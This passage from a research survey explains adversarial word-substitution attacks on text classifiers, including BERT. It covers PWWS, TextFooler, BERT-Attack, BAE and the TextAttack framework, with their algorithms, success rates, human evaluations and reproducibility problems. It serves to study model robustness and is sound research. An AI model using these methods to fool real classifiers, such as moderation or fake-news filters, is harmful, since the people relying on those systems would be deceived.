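| IMDB, LSTM | 86% → 12% | 93% → 88% | 1.70 → 2.08 |
| AG's News, character CNN | 81% → 69% | 63.9% → 58.0% | 2.62 → 2.89 |

On film reviews, the models' accuracy fell by more than 70 points and the workers' by 5, which is good evidence that most of the altered reviews kept their label. This is consistent with Chiang and Lee's finding of poor synonyms in news stories, because IMDB reviews are long. Ren and colleagues give an average of 326 words, so PWWS changed about 12 words per review, and a reader can usually still recognise a negative review with a dozen odd words in it.

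The news result is much weaker evidence. The classifier still labelled 69 of the 100 altered stories correctly, so the workers' accuracy on all 100 could be much higher than their accuracy on the stories that fooled it. The workers also mislabelled more than a third of the original stories, which makes the dataset's labels a doubtful standard for human judgement.

The suspicion scores rose in all three groups, most for the word CNN on IMDB. Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that some synonyms were less accurate than the original words, but concluded that the changes were still hard to notice. They introduced the score to evaluate similarity, but it doesn't measure whether an altered text kept its meaning, since a sentence can look natural and mean something else. They listed a more detailed human study of similarity as future work.

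### The rating that changed from 1/10 to 7

The paper's appendix compares the five attacks on one negative film review. The random attack replaced about 20 words to change the word CNN's label. PWWS replaced only one, changing "1/10" to "7" in "i gave this movie 1/10", and the model's prediction went from negative with about 82% confidence to positive with 89.77%.

These are not synonyms, and the difference directly affects the label. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) built the IMDB dataset, released as the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, from reviews with star ratings. They labelled reviews rated 4 or lower negative and those rated 7 or higher positive, and left out the rest. A reviewer who writes "1/10" has therefore stated the correct label, which would be positive if the rating were 7.

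The rest of the review still asks people not to watch the film and calls it "a huge no-no", so most readers would probably still label the altered version negative, and the model is wrong to call it positive. But PWWS changed the strongest evidence in the text, the stated rating, so the error shows that the model relied too heavily on that rating rather than that a harmless change of wording can mislead it.

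The named-entity rule allows this replacement because it treats "1/10" and "7" as entities of the same type, cardinal numbers, without comparing their values. The rule also takes replacements from the other classes. For a negative review, that means the positive reviews, where Ren and colleagues report that 7 was the most frequent cardinal number. Many of those sevens were probably ratings, so the rule tends to select evidence for the wrong label, much like Samanta and Mehta's genre words. Such a replacement lowers the model's confidence sharply, so $\Delta P^*$ is large and PWWS puts the replacement near the front of the list.

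The paper's formal definition of the rule seems to forbid this choice. It removes every entity that appears in texts with the correct label, and 7 appears in this negative review, where the reviewer rates the photography "7 or 8 out of 10". The caption to the examples describes a looser rule, which takes the most frequent number in the positive class.

Another example in the appendix is a better test of the model. A reviewer complains that it took "three attempts to get through this movie", and PWWS changes "three" to "7". This alters a fact, but the review is still negative. The model's prediction nevertheless switched from negative to positive, with 79% confidence. The model had apparently learned to treat the number 7 as praise wherever it appeared, a weakness that a tester would want to know about.

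Ren and colleagues do not say how many of their successes relied on changing a number. Maheshwary and colleagues list only WordNet as the source of replacements in their tests of PWWS, and on IMDB they measured success rates of 97.5% against BERT and 100% against a recurrent network. So the attack doesn't seem to need altered ratings to succeed on film reviews, although many of its WordNet replacements may be no closer to real synonyms than an altered rating is.

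## 2019–2020: TextFooler and the attacks on BERT

Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in the same year as PWWS. Like PWWS, it replaces the words of a text in order of importance until the model's label changes. It differs mainly in taking candidates from counter-fitted embeddings instead of WordNet, and in rejecting any candidate that fails a check on word similarity, part of speech or sentence similarity. Jin and colleagues also chose a harder target, running TextFooler on BERT models fine-tuned for seven datasets. They noted that almost nobody had yet attacked BERT on text classification.

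### Ranking words by deletion

TextFooler measures the importance of a word by deleting it and running the model on what is left. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the model's score for the correct label $Y$ on the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w_i}$ be the text without the word $w_i$. The importance of the word is

$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if the label stays } Y \\[4pt] \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big) & \text{if the label becomes } \bar{Y} \end{cases}$$

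TextFooler measures a word's importance by how much the correct label's score falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion alone changes the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score.

Suppose a classifier with four topics gives a story a score of 0.70 for Sports and 0.10 for World. Deleting "coach" lowers Sports to 0.30, but no other topic overtakes it, so the importance of "coach" is 0.40. Deleting "team" lowers Sports only to 0.35 but raises World to 0.55, which changes the label. The importance of "team" is the fall in Sports plus the rise in World, or 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80. TextFooler therefore attacks "team" first, although deleting "coach" lowers the Sports score more.

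The second case doesn't affect the order when there are only two labels. A deletion then changes the label exactly when it pushes the correct label's probability below 0.5, so the words whose deletion changes the label already come first.

After the ranking, TextFooler removes stop words such as "the", "when" and "none" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

### Choosing a replacement

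For each remaining word, starting with the most important, the attack does the following:

1. It takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It discards neighbours that have a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text and discards those for which the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score is not above a threshold $\epsilon$.
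4. It runs the target model on the texts that are left. If any of them change the label, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the correct label's score and goes on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words. It has no limit on how many it may replace.

For example, a BERT sentiment model labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. "By" and "the" are stop words, which leaves three words to attack. "Perfect" would probably rank first, because deleting it removes the only praise in the sentence. One of its neighbours is "spotless", also an adjective. The model labels "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence, so the attack stops after one replacement. "Spotless" is a slightly odd word for acting, but the sentence is still clearly praise.

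Unlike the published version of PWWS, TextFooler chooses each replacement based on the text with earlier replacements already made, so it can account for interactions between words. However, it ranks the words by importance only once, at the start.

The preference for similar texts in step 4 applies only to the last replacement. Before that, the attack picks the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, as PWWS does, and relies on the filters to keep out bad synonyms. If a long review needs twelve replacements, the attack chooses the first eleven this way.

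### Similar to which text?

Jin and colleagues describe the third step differently in their prose and their pseudocode. In the prose, the sentence encoder compares each candidate text with the original. In the pseudocode, it compares each candidate with the current altered text, which already contains the earlier replacements. It uses the original for comparison only in the final choice between candidates that change the label.

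Under the second reading, the meaning can drift, because each replacement has to stay close to the previous version but nothing limits the total distance from the original. Suppose the filter allows each replacement to turn the sentence vector by at most half a radian, or about 29 degrees. If every replacement turns it that far in the same direction, the cosine similarity to the original is 0.88 after one replacement, 0.54 after two and 0.07 after three. Real replacements would rarely all turn the vector the same way, but the filter allows it.

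Jin and colleagues released their code, and a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms' *TextFooler* page also lists the test texts, trained models and altered texts as downloads. The evidence from the code favours the drifting version, which compares each candidate with the current text. TextAttack's reimplementation of TextFooler works this way, and its comments describe how the released program differs from the paper.

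Those comments also record that the released program accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, not the published 0.7, so it allows looser synonyms. They also record that the program omits a division by $\pi$ when it turns the angle between two sentence vectors into a similarity score. This slip makes the attack stricter, because a minimum score of 0.5 then limits the angle to the half radian used above instead of a right angle.

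TextAttack's version of TextFooler checks sentence similarity by comparing 15-word passages, and skips the check on anything shorter. If the original program did much the same, the sentence encoder would have had almost no effect on SNLI, where the average hypothesis has eight words. This is consistent with an experiment in which Jin and colleagues switched off the check. BERT's after-attack accuracy on SNLI fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%, while on MR, a set of film-review sentences that average 20 words, it fell from 11.5% to 6.2%.

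The check removes some bad candidates. Without it, the attack replaced "expressive" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive" with "diction". The attack chose "affective" when the check was on, which is an adjective but still not what the reviewer meant.

### What happened to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. These are their results for BERT:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
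|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (inference, mixed genres) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

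TextFooler succeeded in about 85% of its attacks on IMDB and 96% on SNLI. It changed around 13 words of a 215-word IMDB review, and one or two words of an SNLI hypothesis. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball, and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach", which may or may not be true given the premise. When TextFooler changed the hypothesis to "The youngster is at the shore", BERT's prediction changed from neutral to entailment.

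BERT still did better than the older models. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 0.0% and a recurrent network's to 0.3%, and it changed fewer words than it did against BERT. Pre-training apparently made BERT somewhat more robust, but not nearly enough to withstand the attack.

On the Fake News dataset, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model call a real story fake and much harder to make it call a fake story real. Someone spreading fake stories would care about the second, so the 19.3%, which combines both labels, probably overstates how useful the attack would be to them.

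Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with earlier attacks. On IMDB it succeeded on 99.7% of the reviews that a recurrent network had classified correctly, changing 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack had succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. On SNLI the success rates were 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack. But the genetic attack's figures are identical to those Alzantot and colleagues had published for attacks on their own models, with tighter limits on replacements. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether TextFooler's higher success rate came from a better search or from having more replacements to choose from.

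### How much the ranking matters

To test the word ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept everything else the same, including the share of words the attack could change. The figures are for BERT.

| | MR | AG's News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| After-attack accuracy, words ranked by importance | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
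| After-attack accuracy, words in random order | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

Jin and colleagues concluded that the attack becomes ineffective without the word-importance ranking. That is true when the number of changes is fixed. If the attack can replace only three or four words in a 20-word sentence, it matters a great deal whether it replaces "perfect" or "actor".

The ranking of words has a large effect on the success rate only when something limits the number of changes. The comparison of search methods on Yelp had no such limit, and a random order succeeded almost as often as an order based on masking. A random order eventually reaches the important words too, but only after changing many others, so the ranking mainly reduces the number of changes.

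### Transfer between models

The altered IMDB reviews rarely fooled other models. BERT's accuracy was 90.2% on reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, compared with 90.9% on ordinary reviews. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where models labelled between 49% and 68% of the altered pairs correctly. This may be because changing one word of an eight-word hypothesis removes more of the evidence available to any model.

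Jin and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that altered texts transfer better when made for BERT, the more accurate model. On IMDB, the best transfer was from the recurrent network to the convolutional one, which still got 74.9% right. On SNLI, the best transfer was from ESIM, an older inference model, to InferSent, another older model, which got 49.4% right.

### Two judges per task

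Jin and colleagues checked the quality of 100 MR sentences altered to fool a recurrent network and 100 SNLI examples altered to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers did each task after passing a trial batch. They rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, labeled each text, and then compared each altered text with its original.

| | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
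| Grammar of the originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Agreement between labels for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The label agreement is the most useful of these figures. The labels disagreed on about 15% of the SNLI examples. Even if the correct answer really changed in all of those, TextFooler fooled BERT on far more examples than that. Some of the 15% may also be ordinary differences of opinion, since the study doesn't report how often the judges would disagree about an unaltered sentence.

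The similarity score is harder to interpret. Judges rated each altered text "similar", "ambiguous" or "dissimilar", which counted as 1, 0.5 and 0. An average of 0.86 could mean that 14 of 100 texts were rated dissimilar and the rest similar, or that 28 were rated ambiguous and none dissimilar.

The study also left out the long IMDB reviews, and the published examples vary in quality. In one, "The boys are in band uniforms" becomes "The boys are in band garment", which is ungrammatical. In a negative review, "contrived situations" becomes "engineered circumstances", which keeps the general idea but loses some of the criticism. Morris and colleagues later had people rate TextFooler's output again and judged it much less favourably. Researchers still use the attack as a test case. *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) includes a film review altered by TextFooler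 among its examples.

### BERT-Attack: candidates from BERT itself

Counter-fitted embeddings give a word the same neighbours in every context, so an attack may replace "poor" with "broke" in "poor service" as well as in "poor family", even though only "terrible" would fit the first. Two attacks from 2020 tried to fix this by generating candidates with a masked language model (BERT without fine-tuning), whose predictions for a slot depend on the surrounding words.

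*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a pre-trained BERT to attack BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks. The attack masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the correct label's score falls. It then goes down the list, trying the pre-trained model's top $K$ suggestions for each word, and stops at the first suggestion that changes the predicted label. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

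BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place when it uses the pre-trained model to generate suggestions. Li and colleagues explain this with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", the rest of the sentence would fit "dog" equally well. With "cat" visible, the suggestions should stay closer to its meaning. Leaving the words in place also allows a single run of the model to produce suggestions for every position in the text.

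BERT splits rare words into pieces. With $K$ suggestions for each piece, a word in $t$ pieces has $K^t$ possible combinations, so the attack ranks them by their probability under the pre-trained model and keeps the top $K$. If the attack skipped these words, BERT's accuracy on Yelp after the attack would be 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on the same 1,000 texts per dataset as TextFooler. Each cell gives TextFooler's figure first and BERT-Attack's second.

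| Dataset, with BERT as the target | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% → 11.4% | 6.1% → 4.4% | 1,134 → 454 |
| AG's News | 12.5% → 10.6% | 22.0% → 15.4% | 357 → 213 |
| Fake News | 19.3% → 15.5% | 11.7% → 1.1% | 4,403 → 1,558 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 4.0% → 7.4% | 18.5% → 12.4% | 60 → 16 |
| MultiNLI, hypothesis | 9.6% → 7.9% | 15.2% → 8.8% | 78 → 19 |

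BERT-Attack succeeded only slightly more often than TextFooler, by 22 reviews out of 1,000 on IMDB, but it needed fewer than half as many queries on IMDB and changed about a tenth as many words on Fake News. It took 16 seconds to attack an IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack. BERT-Attack did worse than TextFooler on SNLI hypotheses, and Li and colleagues suspected that very short texts give the pre-trained model too little context.

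### Words that fit the slot but change the meaning

A masked language model predicts words that are likely in a given context, and a word's opposite is often just as likely as its synonym. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "the food was good", where BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". The replacement is fluent and grammatical, but it reverses the meaning of the review, so a classifier that changes its label is correct.

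Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of BERT-Attack's candidate substitutes are antonyms of the original word or have nothing to do with it. Counter-fitting had reduced the antonym problem for word embeddings. BERT-Attack removes known antonyms, but only on sentiment tasks. In natural language inference, swapping "asleep" for "awake" can also change the correct answer, and the attack's candidate filter doesn't rule it out.

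Li and colleagues had three annotators label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, and used the majority label. On IMDB, the annotators' accuracy fell from 91% on the original texts to 85% on the altered ones, so most of the altered reviews kept their sentiment. On MultiNLI, it fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in a MultiNLI pair often share words, and replacing a shared word makes the pair hard for people to judge. But if people can no longer label a pair correctly, it is poor evidence that the model made a mistake.

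One of their printed examples has this weakness. The premise changes from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", while the hypothesis is still that all of the rooms have them. The original pair is labelled a contradiction, which makes sense only if "some" implies "not all". BERT labels the altered pair neutral, which is strictly correct, since many rooms can have balconies when all of them do. A film review is a better example. BERT changed its label from positive to negative when "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it", which is clumsy but still a recommendation.

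### BAE: masking, filtering and inserting

BAE, short for BERT-based adversarial examples, hides the word being replaced, so that word has no influence on BERT's suggestions. It compensates with more filters. From BERT's top 50 suggestions, it keeps only those with the same part of speech and a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8. On sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms. If several substitutions change the label, BAE picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, as TextFooler does.

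BAE can also insert a word next to an existing one. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions: replacing only, inserting only, doing either at each position, and doing both. Here is how three of these compare with TextFooler when BERT is the target:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | TextFooler | BAE, replace only | BAE, insert only | BAE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 14.0% |
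| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 19.2% |
| MPQA (opinions) | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.3% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 58.5% |
| TREC (types of question) | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 20.2% |

Garg and Ramakrishnan describe BAE as almost always stronger than TextFooler, but against BERT that advantage depends on inserting words as well as replacing them. The version that only replaces words, as TextFooler does, did worse than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacements proposed by BERT may not fool a classifier built from the same network. However, BERT-Attack also used replacements proposed by BERT and did slightly better than TextFooler on most tasks, so the cause may be BAE's stricter filters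 or its masking of the original word.

The names of the datasets are also misleading. "IMDB" here means 100 test sentences averaging 18 words, while TextFooler's IMDB reviews average 215. The Amazon and Yelp test sets are the same size, so one sentence accounts for one percentage point of any result.

MR allows a closer comparison between the two papers, and TextFooler's results on it differ widely. Jin and colleagues report an after-attack accuracy of 11.5% for BERT, while Garg and Ramakrishnan report 30.7%, although both models started at about 86%. Garg and Ramakrishnan's altered texts had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.65 for Jin and colleagues' texts. Garg and Ramakrishnan probably ran TextFooler with a stricter similarity filter, which would explain most of the 19-point difference.

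BAE's sentences read better than TextFooler's. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacement-only version produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Three annotators rated the naturalness of texts from 1 to 5. On two of the datasets, TextFooler's texts scored 3.17 and 3.41, BAE's replacements 3.91 and 3.89, and the originals 4.26 and 4.35.

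BAE's improvement over TextFooler in preserving meaning was smaller. On the three datasets tested, annotators identified the correct sentiment of 90% to 96% of the original texts, 84% to 85% of the texts with BAE's replacements, and 79% to 83% of the texts with TextFooler's.

The sentence encoder rated texts from the version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words as more similar to the originals than texts from the version that only replaces words. But the same annotators found the texts with insertions less natural and identified the correct sentiment less often. Garg and Ramakrishnan took this as a sign that the encoder is a poor measure of whether an altered text keeps its meaning, even though BAE, like TextFooler, depends on it to filter candidates.

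## 2020: TextAttack, one framework for many attacks

By early 2020 it was hard to tell whether one attack was better than another. *TextAttack*, a paper by a University of Virginia team and TextFooler's lead developer, gives several reasons. Each attack had its own code repository, and researchers tested their attacks on different models and texts. Anyone who rebuilt an attack from the paper alone had to guess at details the paper left out. For example, TextFooler's sentence filter works one way in the paper's prose and another way in its pseudocode.

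TextAttack is a free Python package that rebuilds published attacks from a shared set of parts. A researcher can change one part, keep the rest, and see what difference the change makes.

### The four components

Every attack in the package has four components:

- The goal function tests whether the model's output counts as a success. It also scores how close a text is to succeeding.
- The transformation proposes altered versions of a text, for example by swapping a word for its WordNet synonyms.
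- The constraints are conditions that an altered text must meet, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
- The search method chooses which of the permitted alterations to try and keep.

The transformation and the constraints together define the search space. If $T(x)$ is the set of texts that the transformation can produce from $x$, and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are the constraints, the search space is

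$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in T(x) : C_j(x, x') \text{ is true for every } j \,\}$$

An attack searches $S(x)$ for a text that satisfies the goal function. For a classifier, *Searching for a Search Method* scores each candidate as $1 - F_y(x')$, where $F_y$ is the model's probability for the correct label. If a text has $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ ways to alter it, since each word can stay or be replaced by one of its substitutes. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion altered versions before the constraints remove any, too many for any attack to try, so the choice of search method matters.

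These are the settings that *TextAttack* prints for three attacks:

| | PWWS | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | WordNet synonyms | Up to 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Up to 8 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings |
| Constraints on meaning and grammar | None | Minimum word similarity, matching part of speech, minimum similarity of 15-word passages | At most 20% of words changed, maximum distance between word vectors, language model keeps the best four candidates per position |
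| Search method | Greedy, words ranked by saliency and best synonym | Greedy, words ranked by deletion | Genetic algorithm with 60 texts and up to 20 generations |

All three recipes also leave stop words alone and never change the same word twice.

PWWS and TextFooler have similar search methods, but TextFooler has three constraints on meaning or grammar and PWWS has none. If PWWS succeeds more often on some dataset, that may be entirely because it lacks these constraints.

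Researchers can build a new attack by changing just one component of an existing one. TextFooler attacks classifiers, but with a different goal function, it can attack a translation model using the same synonyms, filters and word ranking. TextAttack includes a suitable goal function, which requires that the new translation share no words with the old one. The attack would rank the words of an English sentence by how much deleting each one improves the goal function's score, then try synonyms in that order.

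That goal function doesn't check whether the new translation is wrong, so an attack counts as a success even if the model translates the altered sentence correctly in entirely different words. The same problem affects TextAttack's other translation goal, minimising BLEU, a score for how many words and short phrases two texts share. TextAttack makes attacks easy to assemble, but the researcher still has to decide whether a successful attack would reveal a fault in the model.

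### Sixteen recipes and the tools around them

The 2020 paper describes 16 ready-made attacks, called recipes, each of which a user can run with a single command. Eight of the 16 use a greedy search with a word ranking, and six take all their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, which means many of the published attacks were similar.

Some recipes have unusual goals. Input reduction deletes as many words as it can without changing the model's label, which may leave a fragment that no reader could classify. Morpheus replaces words with other inflected forms, such as a different tense, to make a translation worse. HotFlip is the only recipe that uses the model's gradients. Seq2Sick, an attack on translation and summarisation models, originally used them too, but TextAttack has only a black-box version.

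*TextAttack* also came with 82 pretrained models, including recurrent and convolutional networks as well as BERT and its relatives. The models cover all nine tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Two groups that attack the same supplied model start from the same weights, which removes one source of disagreement between their studies. Users can also attack their own models by writing a wrapper, short code that takes in text and returns the model's prediction. According to the developers' design notes, the wrapper lets TextAttack work with any machine-learning library.

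Many earlier attack programs split a text into tokens, discarded the original and replaced individual tokens, which could turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack keeps the original text and its punctuation. It also caches the model's output and the constraint check results for each text, so it doesn't have to compute them again. Caching alone made the genetic attack five times faster, because that attack often returns to texts it has already tried.

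TextAttack's augmentation tools reuse its transformations and constraints to make extra training data. They need no target model because they don't check whether the altered texts fool a model. In a test on film-review sentences, augmentation improved a convolutional network's accuracy most when there was little training data. TextAttack can also train a model on the output of its attacks as a defence.

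Augmentation relies on an altered text keeping its label, and some of the package's own examples are poor. The project's page for *TextAttack* shows the embedding-based tool's changes to "What I cannot create, I do not understand". One version acceptably ends in "I do not comprehend", but another begins "What I notable create", which is nonsense, even though the tool requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the old word and the new one.

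### How closely the recipes follow the papers

TextAttack's PWWS recipe leaves out the named-entity rule, so its results cover synonym substitutions only. This probably makes the attack a fairer test, but the rates are not directly comparable with those of Ren and colleagues.

The TextFooler recipe follows the released program where it conflicts with the paper, so it uses the looser word-similarity minimum of 0.5. The program also omits a division by $\pi$ when it computes sentence similarity. TextAttack uses the correct formula and reproduces the effect of the omission by raising the minimum sentence similarity from 0.5 to $1 - 0.5/\pi \approx 0.841$.

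The recipe also lets nouns replace verbs and verbs replace nouns, although Jin and colleagues describe a filter that requires the same part of speech. These swaps may explain why some TextFooler outputs read badly.

TextAttack appears to have introduced a mistake in its printed settings for BAE. The minimum sentence similarity is 0.936338, or $1 - 0.2/\pi$, which is what BAE's published minimum of 0.8 becomes under the correction used for TextFooler's. The corrected number only makes sense for a score based on the angle between sentence vectors, but the settings apply it to the cosine. The recipe therefore accepts vectors up to about 21 degrees apart, when the correction implies a limit of about 11 degrees.

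TextAttack's recipe for the genetic attack has an easier goal than the original. On SNLI, Alzantot and colleagues counted a success only when the prediction changed from "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse. The recipe accepts any wrong label, including "neutral".

*TextAttack* compares the success rates of several recipes with those in the original papers. Here are some of the results:

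| Attack | Target | Original paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, SNLI | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG's News | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Genetic attack | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, AG's News | 72.5% | 83.4% |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| Particle swarm | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |

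TextFooler's results on MR and SNLI match closely. Most of the other results don't, though some of the gaps have known causes. The genetic attack's figure comes from a faster version with a stricter language check, so TextAttack's developers expected it to be lower. The particle swarm recipe has more synonyms to choose from than the original. But every row also involves a different trained model, so a match or a gap is weak evidence of whether the recipe is faithful. The comparison doesn't include PWWS.

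At least one row of the full comparison seems to involve different texts. For BAE against BERT on IMDB, the original rate is 45.9% and TextAttack's is 55.6%, with 3.2% of the words changed. Garg and Ramakrishnan's "IMDB" sentences averaged only 18 words, and changing one word in 18 is already a 5.6% change. TextAttack's run must have used much longer texts, probably whole reviews.

The recipes have also changed over time. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, version 0.2.15 fixed a fault in the word swaps that a masked language model proposes, which both BAE and BERT-Attack depend on. The fault made the attack pick the least probable words first. Version 0.3.7 fixed a problem with PWWS and changed the faster genetic recipe to match its paper. If a study names a recipe but not the TextAttack version, readers cannot be sure which attack it ran.

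### Comparing search methods fairly

The developers used the package to isolate the effect of the search method. *Searching for a Search Method* notes that researchers often introduced a new search method and new constraints together. A higher success rate could then come from a better search or from looser constraints. TextFooler's comparison with the genetic attack had this flaw, since TextFooler filters texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack filters them with a language model.

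The study ran each search method in three fixed search spaces, which took replacement words from neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet synonyms, or HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units. HowNet's candidates share a unit of meaning with the original word but aren't necessarily synonyms. Every replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole text had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original. Replacements from the embeddings also needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the word they replaced.

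The targets were BERT and a recurrent network. The study attacked both on Yelp reviews and MR sentences, and BERT on SNLI as well, which makes 15 experiments in all. These are the results for BERT on Yelp, with no limit on queries:

| Search method | Success, embeddings | Queries, embeddings | Success, HowNet | Queries, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |
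| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Greedy, testing everything again | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| PWWS order | 35.3% | 259 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Order by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |

The search space mattered far more than the search method. With the embeddings, the best method's success rate was 17 points higher than the worst's. Switching the greedy search from the embeddings to HowNet raised its success rate by 54 points. Even substituting words in a random order with HowNet's candidates worked much better than the best search with the embeddings. A higher success rate for a new attack is therefore very little evidence about its search method unless the comparison used the same candidates and constraints.

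The results also show that the genetic algorithm had little advantage over simpler searches. Alzantot and colleagues had compared it with a greedy baseline that picked words at random. Against BERT on Yelp, a greedy search that tested every position did slightly better than the genetic algorithm in all three search spaces and used no more than a third as many queries. The genetic algorithm beat the greedy search on some short texts. With WordNet synonyms on MR, for example, it succeeded on 65.6% of BERT's sentences and the greedy search on 59.4%. But beam search reached 65.8% with 303 queries, while the genetic algorithm used 1,063. Across all 15 experiments, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

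Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues proposed as an attack in 2020, also keeps a population of 60 texts. It mixes each text with the best earlier version of that text and with the best text found so far in the whole population. Particle swarm and beam search had the highest success rates overall. Particle swarm was only 1.2% more successful on average, but it needed about 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out.

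The best search method depends on how many queries the attack is allowed. Ranking words by deletion uses one query per word before the attack has replaced anything, so at the smallest limits a random order did better. With a few more queries on Yelp and MR, the ranking methods did better than random order, and with a larger limit the greedy and beam searches did better still. On SNLI, ranking gave little benefit for the queries it used. With WordNet synonyms and BERT as the target, ranking by deletion succeeded on 46.7% of pairs using 30 queries, while the full greedy search succeeded on 49.6% using 19.

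The search method also affects how much of the text changes, and methods that use fewer queries tend to change more. In attacks on BERT that took substitutes from the embeddings, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, ranking by deletion changed 6.9%, and a random order changed 8.2%. These figures cover only the Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully.

The study recommends beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word ranking for longer texts or when time is short. The release notes for version 0.2.15 also mention a bug that made TextAttack report too few queries, so the study's query counts may be a little low. The bug wouldn't affect the success rates.

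The *TextAttack* project page now advises users not to compare its recipes directly, since each has its own constraints. That advice is easy to miss because the package makes it very simple to run two recipes side by side. How strict the constraints should be is a separate problem, which the developers studied by asking people to rate altered texts.

### The project in 2026

Development of TextAttack paused and later resumed. An April 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the code repository to July 2024. At that point the project had 72 open issues but had not been archived. The latest release is version 0.3.11, and PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, verified its origin on 14 August 2026. The project's page still describes the software as "alpha".

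The page lists 21 recipes, five more than the 2020 paper. Four of the additions implement papers from 2020 and 2021. One of these, Bad Characters, uses invisible characters and lookalike letters instead of synonyms. The fifth, LEAP, is a 2023 variation on the particle swarm search that uses WordNet synonyms. The collection therefore mainly covers attacks published up to 2021, and running every recipe against a current model does not test it against the attacks designed for such models.

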